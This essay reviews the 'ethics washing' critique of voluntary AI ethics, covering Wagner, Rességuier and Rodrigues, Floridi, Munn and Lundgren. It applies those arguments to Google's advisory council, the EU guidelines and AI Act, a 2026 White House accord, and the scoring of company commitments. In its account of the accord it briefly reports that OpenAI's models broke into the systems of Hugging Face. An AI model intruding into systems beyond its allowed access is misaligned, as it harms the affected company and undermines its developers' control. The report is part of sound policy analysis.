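# The ethics-washing critique: Wagner, Rességuier and Rodrigues, and Bietti on voluntary AI ethics

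## What ethics washing means and where the charge came from

Ethics washing is the use of the language or institutions of ethics to look responsible and deflect criticism or regulation without changing conduct. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", a company's pretence of being kinder to the environment than it is. Scholars and journalists took up the newer term from 2018 on, as technology companies and governments published dozens of sets of ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI) and set up accompanying boards. They charged that these voluntary measures served to prevent, delay or weaken binding law by offering something softer in its place.

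One of the standard examples is an advisory council that Google announced on 26 March 2019 and closed nine days later. Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, described the plan in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). Eight outsiders were to meet four times that year, starting in April, and give Google their views on hard questions under its AI Principles of June 2018, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The members included Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank.

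By 1 April almost a thousand people, including Google staff and academics, had signed a letter objecting to the council's membership, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). In the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2021) writes that 2,556 Google workers petitioned for the removal of James, whom she describes as an anti-LGBT advocate. On 4 April Google added a note to Walker's post saying that the council could not work "in the current environment" and that the company was ending it. Bietti discusses the episode alongside Google's firing of the AI researcher Timnit Gebru in December 2020.

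The episode is weaker evidence of ethics washing than its fame suggests. The employees objected to who sat on the council, and nobody found out whether the council could have changed a product. Walker's post gave the members no power to stop anything, only the task of offering perspectives to "inform" Google's work. But a company can act on advice that it is free to ignore. To show that an advisory board is a sham, a critic needs to know what the company did with the advice, and this board closed before it could publish the report Walker had promised.

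### Two kinds of rule

The charge rests on a contrast between self-regulation, in which a company or industry sets, monitors and enforces its own rules, and binding regulation, which a public authority makes and courts or regulators can enforce. Google's AI Principles are an example of self-regulation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, is binding, but the AI principles that G20 ministers agreed on in June 2019 are not, although governments wrote them. Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, describe both and ask whether anyone can enforce ethics statements.

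Fundamental rights are legally binding, and a person can claim them in court. In the EU, the Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees them. A principle on a company's website does not by itself give anyone a legal claim, even if it uses the same words as the Charter.

### Washing, shopping and lobbying

Seven weeks after Google closed the council, Floridi (2019), one of its former members, published *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, which described five malpractices in how technology businesses handle ethics. He called ethics washing "ethics bluewashing" and defined it as making unsubstantiated or misleading claims, or taking superficial measures, "in order to appear more digitally ethical than one is". The superficial measures included advisory groups that may be powerless or insufficiently critical, and he disclosed in a footnote that he had belonged to Google's.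 He listed the motives as distracting the public, covering up behaviour that ought to improve, saving money, and perhaps winning some goodwill over competitors.

Ethics shopping means choosing, from the many available sets of principles, the ones that least constrain what one already does. Floridi thought the number of documents made this easy, since more than 70 sets of recommendations on AI ethics had appeared in the two years before spring 2019 alone. A company could mix and match principles until it had a code that justified its existing conduct. He conceded that much of the variety was in the wording, but he worried that loose wording lets each company interpret a principle in its own way, so outsiders can't tell whether two companies are following the same one.

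Floridi kept a separate name, ethics lobbying, for the use of ethics "to delay, revise, replace, or avoid good and necessary legislation" or its enforcement. (His last two malpractices lie further from the debate: ethics dumping, the export of unethical research to places with weaker rules, and ethics shirking, doing less ethical work wherever it seems to pay less.)

Suppose a company sells facial recognition. It engages in shopping when it looks over the published principles and adopts a set that doesn't cover surveillance. It engages in washing when it cites those principles to advertise its products as ethical but keeps selling them to the same buyers in the same way. It engages in lobbying, in Floridi's sense, when a parliament takes up a bill on facial recognition and the company's representatives point to the principles and ask the members to wait. Lobbying takes more evidence to prove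 than the other two. A critic can detect washing by comparing what a company claims with what it does, but to prove lobbying, the critic must show that a law was proposed or expected and that the company used its ethics programme against it.

Floridi's definition of ethics lobbying applies only when the law at stake is "good and necessary." A company that offers a voluntary code to stop a badly drafted law is not guilty of it, so anyone who makes the accusation has to defend the law as well. Floridi wrote that self-regulation cannot replace law but can complement it where no legislation exists yet, where existing legislation needs interpretation, or where something is legal but still better left undone. One of his complaints about lobbying was that the mere suspicion of it discredits honest self-regulation. He also answered the argument that such lobbying fails in the long run because legislation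 eventually catches up, saying that it can do a lot of damage in the meantime.

Other writers define the term differently. Ben Green, who edited the special issue in which Bietti's article appeared, includes resistance to government regulation in his definition of ethics washing, so it covers lobbying. In *When There's no Fun in Funding*, a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, ethics washing can mean invoking ethical principles without any real intention of taking them seriously. The post gives the example of an ethicist on a research team with a technology firm, whose colleagues promise to implement his recommendations and then set them aside.

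Intent is hard to establish from outside. If ethics washing requires bad faith, a sincere ethics office that achieves nothing has failed, but it isn't ethics washing. Floridi's phrase "in order to" also implies a purpose, but anyone with access to the facts can check the other half of his definition, whether a claim has support. The difficulty of establishing intent persists, as the title of Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade's *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (2025) reflects. The paper applies the term to ethics offices that exist as symbols.

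### The wave of principles

The documents came after a run of scandals. In his introduction to *Technology Ethics in Action*, Green recalls the news in 2018 that the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users for political advertising, and that Google was helping the US Department of Defense to analyse drone footage. Microsoft, Google and IBM published principles, some of which were hard to disagree with, such as "AI should be socially beneficial". Facebook, the AI laboratory DeepMind and Axon, which sells equipment to the police, had ethics teams or advisory boards. Green cites an analysis of 36 prominent sets of AI principles. Two came out in 2014, which he gives as the earliest year of the count, and 16 came out in 2018.

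In the fullest early survey, *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found 84 documents, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies issued 19, alliances of companies four, government agencies 18 and intergovernmental bodies eight. A charge against companies alone would therefore not cover most of these documents. Twenty came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, while no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

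Jobin and her co-authors then sorted the contents by principle and found that no principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (the duty not to do harm) and responsibility in 60 each, privacy in 47, sustainability in 14, and solidarity in six.

The documents agreed on the headings but disagreed about what they meant. Under transparency, for example, some asked for the release of source code, others for information about the data or a system's limits, and others only for disclosure that AI was in use. Since the lists mostly agree, a company gains little from ethics shopping for an unusual one, but it gains a lot from a word like "transparency" that already fits whatever it discloses. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main proponents of audits, which allow outside checks, while technical solutions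 came mostly from the private sector. Jobin and colleagues noted that critics already suspected companies of using such documents to escape regulation altogether. Their survey could not test this suspicion because it covered what the documents contained, not what happened to any law.

### Where the words came from

The phrase "ethics washing" was in use before Thomas Metzinger, the University of Mainz philosopher often credited with coining it, used it. The reference list of Delacroix and Wagner (2021), *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, includes a 2016 report titled *New paradigm or ethics washing? An analysis of Facebook's ethics report*, which Katherine O'Keefe and Daragh O Brien wrote for Castlebridge, an Irish data consultancy. In 2018 Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, used the phrase in the subtitle of a short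 chapter, *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018). His first footnote credits it to a talk that the internet-law scholar Chris Marsden had given in Cambridge on 29 May of that year.

Metzinger made the phrase "ethics washing" famous in April 2019. He was one of the 52 members of the expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, and he attacked the guidelines in a newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, as soon as they were out. He called them a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject. Later that month he told a reporter that corporations had built an "industry" of ethics washing, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). He said the companies were paying for academic research to create an illusion of action and stall real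 regulation. In Floridi's terms, he was accusing them of lobbying. Metzinger's version spread so widely that Delacroix and Wagner associated the phrase with him in 2021, although Wagner had credited Marsden three years earlier.

The term "ethics shopping" comes from a 2018 statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. Wagner reports that the group blamed the danger on "regulatory patchworks", or uneven rules. A year later, Floridi blamed the abundance of voluntary codes.

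The complaint predates these terms. Delacroix and Wagner trace it to the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who objected, long before the AI boom, that people use ethics to gloss over conflicts of power.

The best-known versions of the charge appear in three texts. Wagner argued in a 2018 chapter that companies and governments were treating ethics as an easy alternative to regulation, and he proposed six minimum criteria for telling serious commitments from empty ones. Anaïs Rességuier and Rowena Rodrigues argued in 2020 that AI ethics had become toothless because people treated it as a softer copy of law, a list of principles to comply with. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020, revised 2021), Bietti criticised both the corporate misuse of ethics and "ethics bashing", her term for dismissing ethics or moral philosophy altogether because companies misuse the word.

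### From "ethics" to "safety"

All three papers were written when companies often talked about ethics. OpenAI now seldom does. For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (January 2026), Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo collected 424 articles that OpenAI had published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16, or 3.8%, contain any form of the word "ethics". Eleven of those use it once, and the others use it two or three times. The article with the highest concentration of the word announces a new chief compliance officer, whose job title at Uber had included it.

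Counting mentions gives a fairer comparison than counting articles. In 2024, the peak year for all three terms, "ethics" came up seven times, "risk" 386 times, and "safe" and "safety" together 687 times. OpenAI's research papers and reports use "ethics" more often, in 31 of 180, and two of the three that use it most had co-authors from outside the company. On the website, even research articles tagged "Ethics & Safety" rarely used the word: of the 52 with that tag, seven had "ethics" in the body.

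The counts by Wilfley and colleagues do not establish their conclusion that they have found significant ethics washing. OpenAI hardly uses the word "ethics", so it is not hiding behind that word. If the charge still applies, it has to concern the company's use of "safety", "risk" and "responsible" instead. Wilfley and colleagues do argue for this, writing that talk of safety favours technical staff and compliance work and marginalises questions of justice and the people whom the systems affect. That is plausible as an account of what one company emphasises.

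Word counts are an imprecise measure, though. "Policy" came up 143 times on the website in 2017, mostly because in reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, a "policy" is the rule by which a program chooses its actions. Some mentions of "safety" are also technical. In 2019, many referred to Safety Gym, a set of test environments for reinforcement learning programs. Wilfley and her co-authors leave it to later research to compare OpenAI's statements with its technical practice and its compliance with regulation. Until someone does, the 687 mentions of safety don't show how much safety work OpenAI did.

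## Wagner's argument that ethics is used to escape regulation

Wagner calls his five-page 2018 chapter a provocation, and he leaves some steps of the argument implicit. Policymakers agree that "something must be done" about a new technology but struggle to say what, so ethics appeals to them as the easy option. It suits companies that would rather not have rules and governments that are unable or unwilling to write them. If a company or public body breaks an ethical commitment it has adopted, the people it injures cannot enforce that commitment in court. The commitments still count politically as a response, which reduces the pressure to pass a law and leaves people's rights less protected than if nobody had offered ethics as an alternative.

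The point about courts is close to true by definition, since a commitment that injured people could enforce would be a law or a contract. The point about political pressure is a claim about how voters and officials behave, and Wagner supports it only with examples. His examples include a 2016 Microsoft proposal for an international body to identify who is behind cyberattacks, in which states would play a minor part, and a 2017 RAND Corporation proposal that would exclude states altogether. These are evidence that some people wanted to govern technology without governments, but neither proposal used ethics to do so.

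Wagner objects only to substituting ethics for law. He writes that the two exist in parallel and can meet in the design of a technology.

### DeepMind and the patient records

Wagner's main example is Google's DeepMind. He describes a conference panel at which a member of its ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company was acting. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, which she blamed on the British government.

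This is decent evidence of ethics washing, though it rests on one employee's remarks. It is poor evidence of an escape from regulation. Data protection law already covered the transfer. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free, the London hospital trust that had handed over the records, had broken that law. DeepMind launched its ethics research unit in October, three months later, too late to head off a law that the regulator had already applied. The panellist could still use ethics to change the subject, from whether DeepMind had a right to the records to what sort of company it was. (The regulator's ruling was against the trust, a public body, so her remark had some footing.)

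### "Potential fundamental rights"

For a government example, Wagner turns to the European Commission. In 2018 it announced that it would draw up ethics guidelines for AI on the basis of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and that these would build on a statement by its advisory group on ethics. He asks why the Commission did not simply call for companies to implement the Charter. The advisory group's principles overlapped with it only in part. They included human dignity, added sustainability, and left out freedom of assembly and cultural rights. (Wagner calls sustainability "completely unrelated" to fundamental rights, which is too strong, since Article 37 of the Charter mentions sustainable development.)

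The Commission was treating fundamental rights as ethical imperatives that companies should follow voluntarily, and it threatened stricter rules if they didn't. Wagner calls these "potential fundamental rights". But the Commission never specified what would trigger the stricter rules or what they would contain. Nobody could claim the rights until it acted, and Wagner expected it to act only after companies had violated them often and publicly.

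People who want a potential right to become a real one therefore have a strange incentive to hope for violations. Wagner asks whether a conscientious company ought to commit them frequently to bring the law about. A company that wants to avoid such a law has reason to keep its violations few or hide them, and hiding them may well be cheaper.

Ethics guidelines can't turn a Charter right against a public authority into a merely potential one, because the Charter stays in force whatever the Commission's experts write. But Article 51 addresses the Charter to EU institutions and to member states when they apply EU law, so a person with a complaint against a private company usually needs a more specific statute, such as the General Data Protection Regulation. Where no such statute exists, "potential" describes the person's position fairly well.

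### Six criteria, tried on the White House Accord

For Wagner, a thick approach has to meet at least these six criteria, and one that falls short is thin:

1. It involves all relevant stakeholders from outside, early and regularly.
2. It provides for external, independent oversight, which need not be public.
3. It makes decisions transparently, with the reasons for them.
4. It has a stable, non-arbitrary list of standards and can justify why it chose those values over others.
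5. It does not substitute ethics for fundamental rights or human rights.
6. It states clearly how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

Wagner judged that neither DeepMind's efforts nor the Commission's planned guidelines addressed many of these. The General Data Protection Regulation, a law, came close to the thick approach.

A more recent case is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Trump has adopted "Super Intelligence" as his term for AI in general (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) gives the fullest account of the text. Each company commits to four layers of control: internal monitoring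 of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended; an internal team that checks the monitoring; an independent outside auditor or evaluator; and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

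The Accord does badly on external participation. The president and the companies agreed on it among themselves, and the regular meetings it provides for are between the companies. It gives no role to customers, employees or people a model might harm.

It does best on oversight. Wagner allows for oversight that isn't public, so an outside auditor fits his wording. But the company picks its own auditor, and it can meet the December deadline by signing a contract because, as Stan points out, nothing fixes when the auditors must finish.

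The public will learn something about the companies' plans from the roadmaps. The criterion also requires the reasons behind decisions, but under the Accord the auditors and safety teams report to the board committee. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported, based on internal emails, that OpenAI had disregarded staff warnings about security months before its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). None of the four layers would require a company to publish or explain such a decision.

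Most of the standards are still to come, and the minimum standards due in January are internal. The signatories named cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack into systems in unintended ways, but did not justify the selection. They also plan to update their standards as models improve. This fits poorly with a demand for a stable list, though the demand may be the problem here, because a fixed list of dangers would soon be out of date.

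The Accord does not substitute for existing rights, since it removes no legal claims. According to Duball, OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in under a Californian computer-fraud statute, and the suit does not depend on any voluntary promise. But the Accord creates no new claims, and it takes the place of a federal statute that might have created some.

The pact does not meet the last criterion, a clear statement about existing law. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but this concerns future law, and they did not address conflicts with existing law. Trump called the pact "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it. When asked about misuse, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that can pursue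 a company for deceiving consumers with promises it doesn't keep.

The Accord is thin by Wagner's standard, since he treats all six criteria as a minimum. Readers who want self-regulation would not count this against it, because they want a pact to take the place of a statute. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation standard. Wagner's criteria also leave out whether an organisation's conduct changed. All six concern how it makes and frames its commitments, so a company could satisfy every one and carry on as before.

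### Do voluntary measures lower the pressure for law?

The best test of this premise comes from outside AI. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules. When companies adopted fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes, all three groups became less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

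The experiment supports a claim for which Wagner had only examples. The result for officials matters most because they can act on their preferences. The experiment also suggests that a company need not offer much. But answers in an experiment may not predict votes in a legislature, which lobbyists, parties and scandals also influence. People may also react differently to AI, whose risks are less familiar to them than those of pollution.

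If the finding about whole industries carries over, the Accord should have a weaker effect than a universal pact, since Microsoft and Amazon are not among its six signatories. The sequence of events in Washington makes any effect hard to see. On 15 September, two weeks before the signing, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act, though bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee could have advanced that week. OpenAI was the company most supportive of the talks, according to Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026). On the day of the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He told reporters that technology had made an earlier House report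 on AI obsolete and that consensus was elusive.

The inaction predated the Accord, but the Accord may have prolonged it by giving politicians something to point to. Duball describes the pact as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes and Congress can't agree on. This matches Wagner's often forgotten point that governments choose voluntary measures over regulation as readily as companies do.

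### The EU guidelines and the law that followed

Europe offers a longer record because its guidelines were followed by a binding law. In a 2019 newspaper article, Metzinger described how the expert group drafted the guidelines. He and a colleague were assigned to draw up "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. The group's chair, a former Nokia executive, gently asked him whether they could take out the phrase "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and others who wanted a positive vision then insisted on removing "red lines" as well, and the published text used the phrase "critical concerns".

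This is one participant's story, and an angry participant's. But the change of wording is there in the published guidelines for anyone to check.

Delacroix and Wagner also object to how the experts treated rights. The draft of December 2018 described fundamental rights as the "bedrock" of its principles and then reduced them to five: do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair, and operate transparently. They argue that this leaves out freedom of expression, because a right has a legal content that "do good" lacks. They expect engineers to prefer the short version because it is easier to build into a system, and they add that the experts could then claim to have "integrated" fundamental rights. The final text of April 2019 had four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It dropped "do good", so they are a little unfair to keep using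 that phrase against the final version. Their main point also applies to "fairness", since a person who has lost a job because of a biased system needs to know which kinds of discrimination are illegal.

Delacroix and Wagner also broaden the original thesis. They write that ethics boards and guidelines will have done their job if they can prevent legal regulation "or at least shape or reduce the scope of" it. The EU is a counterexample to the narrower claim that guidelines prevent law. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, three months after the guidelines appeared, while she was seeking election as Commission president. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Wagner thought the Commission would wait until companies had broken the guidelines frequently and publicly, but the promise came too soon for that to have happened.

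The two years between the guidelines and the proposal for the AI Act are weak evidence that the guidelines delayed it, because the previous Commission was near the end of its term in spring 2019 and was unlikely to start a major bill. There is better evidence that the guidelines helped prepare the Act. In June 2019 the same expert group recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, and the Act's preamble refers to the seven requirements in the group's guidelines, which gave the drafters a vocabulary to use.

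It is harder to tell whether industry's influence on the guidelines narrowed the law, but Metzinger's red lines give a rough measure. One of the three that the experts' text had softened, a ban on social scoring, returned as enforceable law in the Act and has applied since February 2025. The Act excludes military systems, but this has a separate explanation, since national security remains the responsibility of member states. It has no general ban on AI that people cannot understand or control, and only requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them.

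The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Its stated reason was that the technical standards companies need for compliance were not ready. Even if the proposal was a way to escape regulation, it did not use ethics to do so.

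### Companies that ask for law

The hardest cases for Wagner's argument are companies that request regulation. Delacroix and Wagner noted that Microsoft called for rules on facial recognition in 2018, and that Facebook called for rules on harmful content, elections and privacy in 2019. They found these calls easy to dismiss but took them as a sign of a real gap in the law.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) by proposing a law for the leading AI companies. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI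 leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes public rules to its own advantage, for example by supporting requirements that its smaller rivals can't afford.

Amodei had also signed the Accord. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that he told reporters at the time it was only "a start", while Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start. In this episode, the person who treated the voluntary measure as sufficient worked for the government, and a company head was asking for more law. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 therefore counts against Wagner's thesis if it is that companies use ethics to escape regulation, but the episode fits quite well with the thesis that voluntary commitments let whoever dislikes a law do without one.

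A critic who can't show that a company is escaping regulation can't simply accuse it of capture instead. If opposing law counts as evasion, adopting a voluntary code as washing and requesting law as capture, the company is guilty whatever it does. Sacks's charge of capture needs its own evidence, such as a provision that burdens competitors and spares Anthropic. Some of Amodei's provisions would bind Anthropic itself, and the waiting period would weigh most on whichever company is ahead. That doesn't settle his motives, since a company can accept a burden that its rivals share. A better test would be Anthropic's response if lawmakers amended the plan against its interest, for instance by adding a right for injured people to sue, which Wagner found missing from voluntary commitments.

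## Rességuier and Rodrigues on AI ethics without teeth

Like Wagner, Anaïs Rességuier and Rowena Rodrigues, who worked on the EU-funded research project SIENNA, worried about what happens to law when ethics takes its place, but they also worried about what happens to ethics. In *AI ethics should not remain toothless!* (2020), they argue that ethics has "powerful teeth" that the AI field barely uses. They say people reduce ethics to a set of principles, expect those principles to function as law, and then complain that they have no force.

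Rességuier and Rodrigues call this softer copy of law a "law conception of ethics". The phrase comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whose 1958 essay "Modern Moral Philosophy" they cite. Anscombe argued that people kept talking about moral obligation as if someone had laid down a law, even after many of them had stopped believing in the divine lawgiver who had made sense of such talk. Similarly, a company's AI principles read like commands but have no lawgiver behind them.

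Such a copy lacks the sanctions of law. It also lacks the critical power of ethics, because someone checking a product against a list is unlikely to ask whether the company should build it at all. In a follow-up essay, *Ethics as attention to context* (2021), Rességuier and Rodrigues explain that industry likes it anyway because a law may draw hard lines that restrict innovation, while principles leave leeway. This is a reasonable inference from the companies' interests, though a company could also prefer principles because its products change faster than laws.

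"Toothless" can therefore mean two things. A principle may lack enforcement, so that a company faces no penalty for breaking it. Or the people who apply it may fail to notice what is new or unjust in a situation, and then a penalty wouldn't help. Suppose a company promises fairness, and an inspector with the power to fine it checks that its hiring program treats men and women alike. If the workers who labelled the program's training data were paid very little and had no social security, the inspector will miss this, because labour conditions aren't on the inspection checklist.

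Pär Segerdahl, who edits the Ethics Blog at Uppsala University, reads the 2020 article as mostly about the failure to notice. He writes that the avoidance of regulation is one problem, but that "above all" a law conception of ethics does not help anyone think clearly about new situations. Rességuier and Rodrigues leave enforcement to law and direct their own remedy at the failure to notice.

### Attention to context and power

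They take it from the ethics of care, a school of moral philosophy that began in the 1980s with the work of Carol Gilligan. Its followers start from particular people and their circumstances instead of from general rules. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* gives an example from course admissions. A middling grade from a student whose school lacked teachers and supplies may show more determination than a better grade from a well-resourced school, but a program that uses only grades can't account for this difference.

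Rességuier and Rodrigues argue that principles miss such things by design. Their example is the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own race, gender or wealth. This makes the choice impartial, but Rességuier and Rodrigues think it also hides the differences that determine whom AI harms. They cite *Gender Shades*, which found that face analysis worked best on white men and worst on Black women.

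Rességuier and Rodrigues are a little hard on Rawls here. His veil hides who you are, but it doesn't hide general facts about society, and someone who might turn out to be a Black woman has an excellent reason to reject a system that fails Black women. The drafters of AI principles often didn't know about such failures, which somebody had to go out and find. That still supports Rességuier and Rodrigues's practical advice to bring in social scientists and the communities an AI system affects, and to pay attention to who holds power over whom.

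The essay also draws attention to two facts that few people would discover by thinking harder about the word "fairness". Data centres consume huge amounts of energy, although talk of "the cloud" makes AI sound weightless. Poorly paid "micro-workers" on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk also do by hand what companies present as automatic.

Rességuier and Rodrigues ask how anyone can give general guidance if ethics depends so much on the situation. They answer that guidance should put people in a position to judge for themselves, for instance through impact assessments or protection for whistleblowers. They compare research ethics, where a committee still has to decide what the guidelines mean for a particular study. So they would keep principles and add to them.

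One of their examples complicates the division of labour between law and attention. Google employees protested against Project Maven, the company's work on AI for American military drones, because they saw something wrong in it without an ethicist's help. Rességuier and Rodrigues write that such workers need protection from the consequences of speaking up. An employer's promise of protection is as voluntary as its other principles, so attention also needs some support from law.

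The essay ends with recommendations to six groups, from AI ethicists to teachers of science and engineering. Some are specific, such as considering not developing a system. Others, such as telling policymakers to "be wary of the AI hype", are as vague as the principles the authors criticise, and nobody enforces any of the recommendations. One of the journal's referees approved *Ethics as attention to context* and two approved it with reservations. The same tally accompanies Grandjean's *Referee report* (2021) on the first version.

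### Munn's charge and Lundgren's reply

Luke Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes further and argues that the effort spent on principles would be better spent elsewhere. Citing Rességuier and Rodrigues, he accepts that the principles are toothless, and he adds two more complaints. He calls the principles meaningless, because people disagree about what words like "fairness" and "privacy" require, and a company can pick whichever meaning suits its product. He also calls them isolated, because ethics hardly figures in engineers' courses or workplaces, so a code of ethics comes too late to change much.

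His best evidence is an experiment by McNamara and colleagues on software engineering students and professional developers. The researchers told some of them to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and found no discernible difference between their decisions and those of a control group. Such direct tests of whether a code changes decisions are rare in this debate, but this one tested a code on its own, without training or sanctions.

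Munn finally argues that principles are dangerous as well as useless, because in a "zero-sum world" they take money and expertise from better work. He gives no figures for this. Principles can also call for much of the work he recommends, such as audits and documentation of datasets.

The philosopher Björn Lundgren replied in 2023, defending guidelines against Munn. He thought Munn had picked bad examples. Some guidelines go well beyond abstract nouns and set requirements, such as telling users clearly what a system can and cannot do, and a requirement is good enough if someone who isn't an ethicist can tell whether a company has met it. Lundgren added that Munn's alternatives, such as transparency, were already common in the guidelines he attacked. (Munn could grant this and still ask what anybody did about it.)

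Lundgren agreed that guidelines have no teeth by themselves, but he did not count this as a fault in them, because enforcement can come from elsewhere. A law can leave gaps for guidelines to fill, or a company can issue a legally binding declaration that it follows a particular set of guidelines and become liable if it doesn't. He also pointed to the CE mark on products sold in Europe, with which the manufacturer itself certifies that a product meets EU standards on matters such as health and safety.

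Lundgren answers the charge that guidelines are useless. An unenforced guideline can still be well drafted, and a well-drafted one is useful when a legislature or court needs it, as the EU's guidelines were when the Commission wrote the AI Act. But he concedes the charge that guidelines are toothless, because his main proposals rely on law for enforcement. Manufacturers can often certify themselves for the CE mark, but EU law requires the mark on the products it covers, and public authorities can remove noncompliant products from the market. The binding declaration is the most voluntary of his proposals, and its weakness is that the company decides whether to make one and can choose guidelines it already satisfies.

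Rességuier and Rodrigues could accept nearly all of this, since they never thought principles were self-enforcing. Lundgren's mechanisms do less to address the failure to notice ethical problems. Some of the guidelines he cites require companies to consult the groups their systems affect. That would help, but a company that certifies itself against a list has no reason to look for problems the list omits.

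### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing models for dangers, protecting them from theft, and reporting their limits. The government set up no way to monitor them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the wording of the commitments to break them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored all 16 signatories on each, using what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

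The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, then Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13%. A zero on an indicator means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, not that the company broke its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have decent reasons not to reveal how they protect a model.

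Security was still the worst area. The commitment was to protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that would let anyone who stole them run the model. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir, a data-analysis company, gets zero in the text but full marks in the detailed table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies make no models that produce either, and most of those got their points without doing anything. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which, as Wang and colleagues point out, they already have a commercial incentive to do. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering the teams responsible for trust and safety.

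These results count against the simplest version of Munn's claim, since some companies did much of what they had promised. But the study can't establish whether they did it because they had promised, since it has no comparison with companies that didn't sign or with what the signatories would have done otherwise. The scores suggest that companies did best where a promise required little of them, though a few results point the other way, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements to give a government institute access to their models for testing.

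The scoring also gives a rough measure of how vague the commitments were. The two researchers at first agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. Meta received its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. That is close to what Munn means by a meaningless principle. But 76% agreement is fairly high for promises this loosely worded, and it fits Lundgren's view that people can make principles checkable if they put in the effort.

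### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the American company that makes the Taser and dominates the country's market for police body cameras, is a longer test with more at stake. In 2019 its AI ethics board of outside experts advised that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras, and the company followed the advice. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said that the technology "raises serious ethical concerns", according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025).

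Axon gave up a product feature on the recommendation of a voluntary board, whereas Google's council never led to such a change. The board wasn't the only influence, since civil liberties campaigners were pressing the whole industry to stop selling face recognition to the police. But Axon's decision is hard to describe as ethics washing, because the company's conduct matched its statement for about six years.

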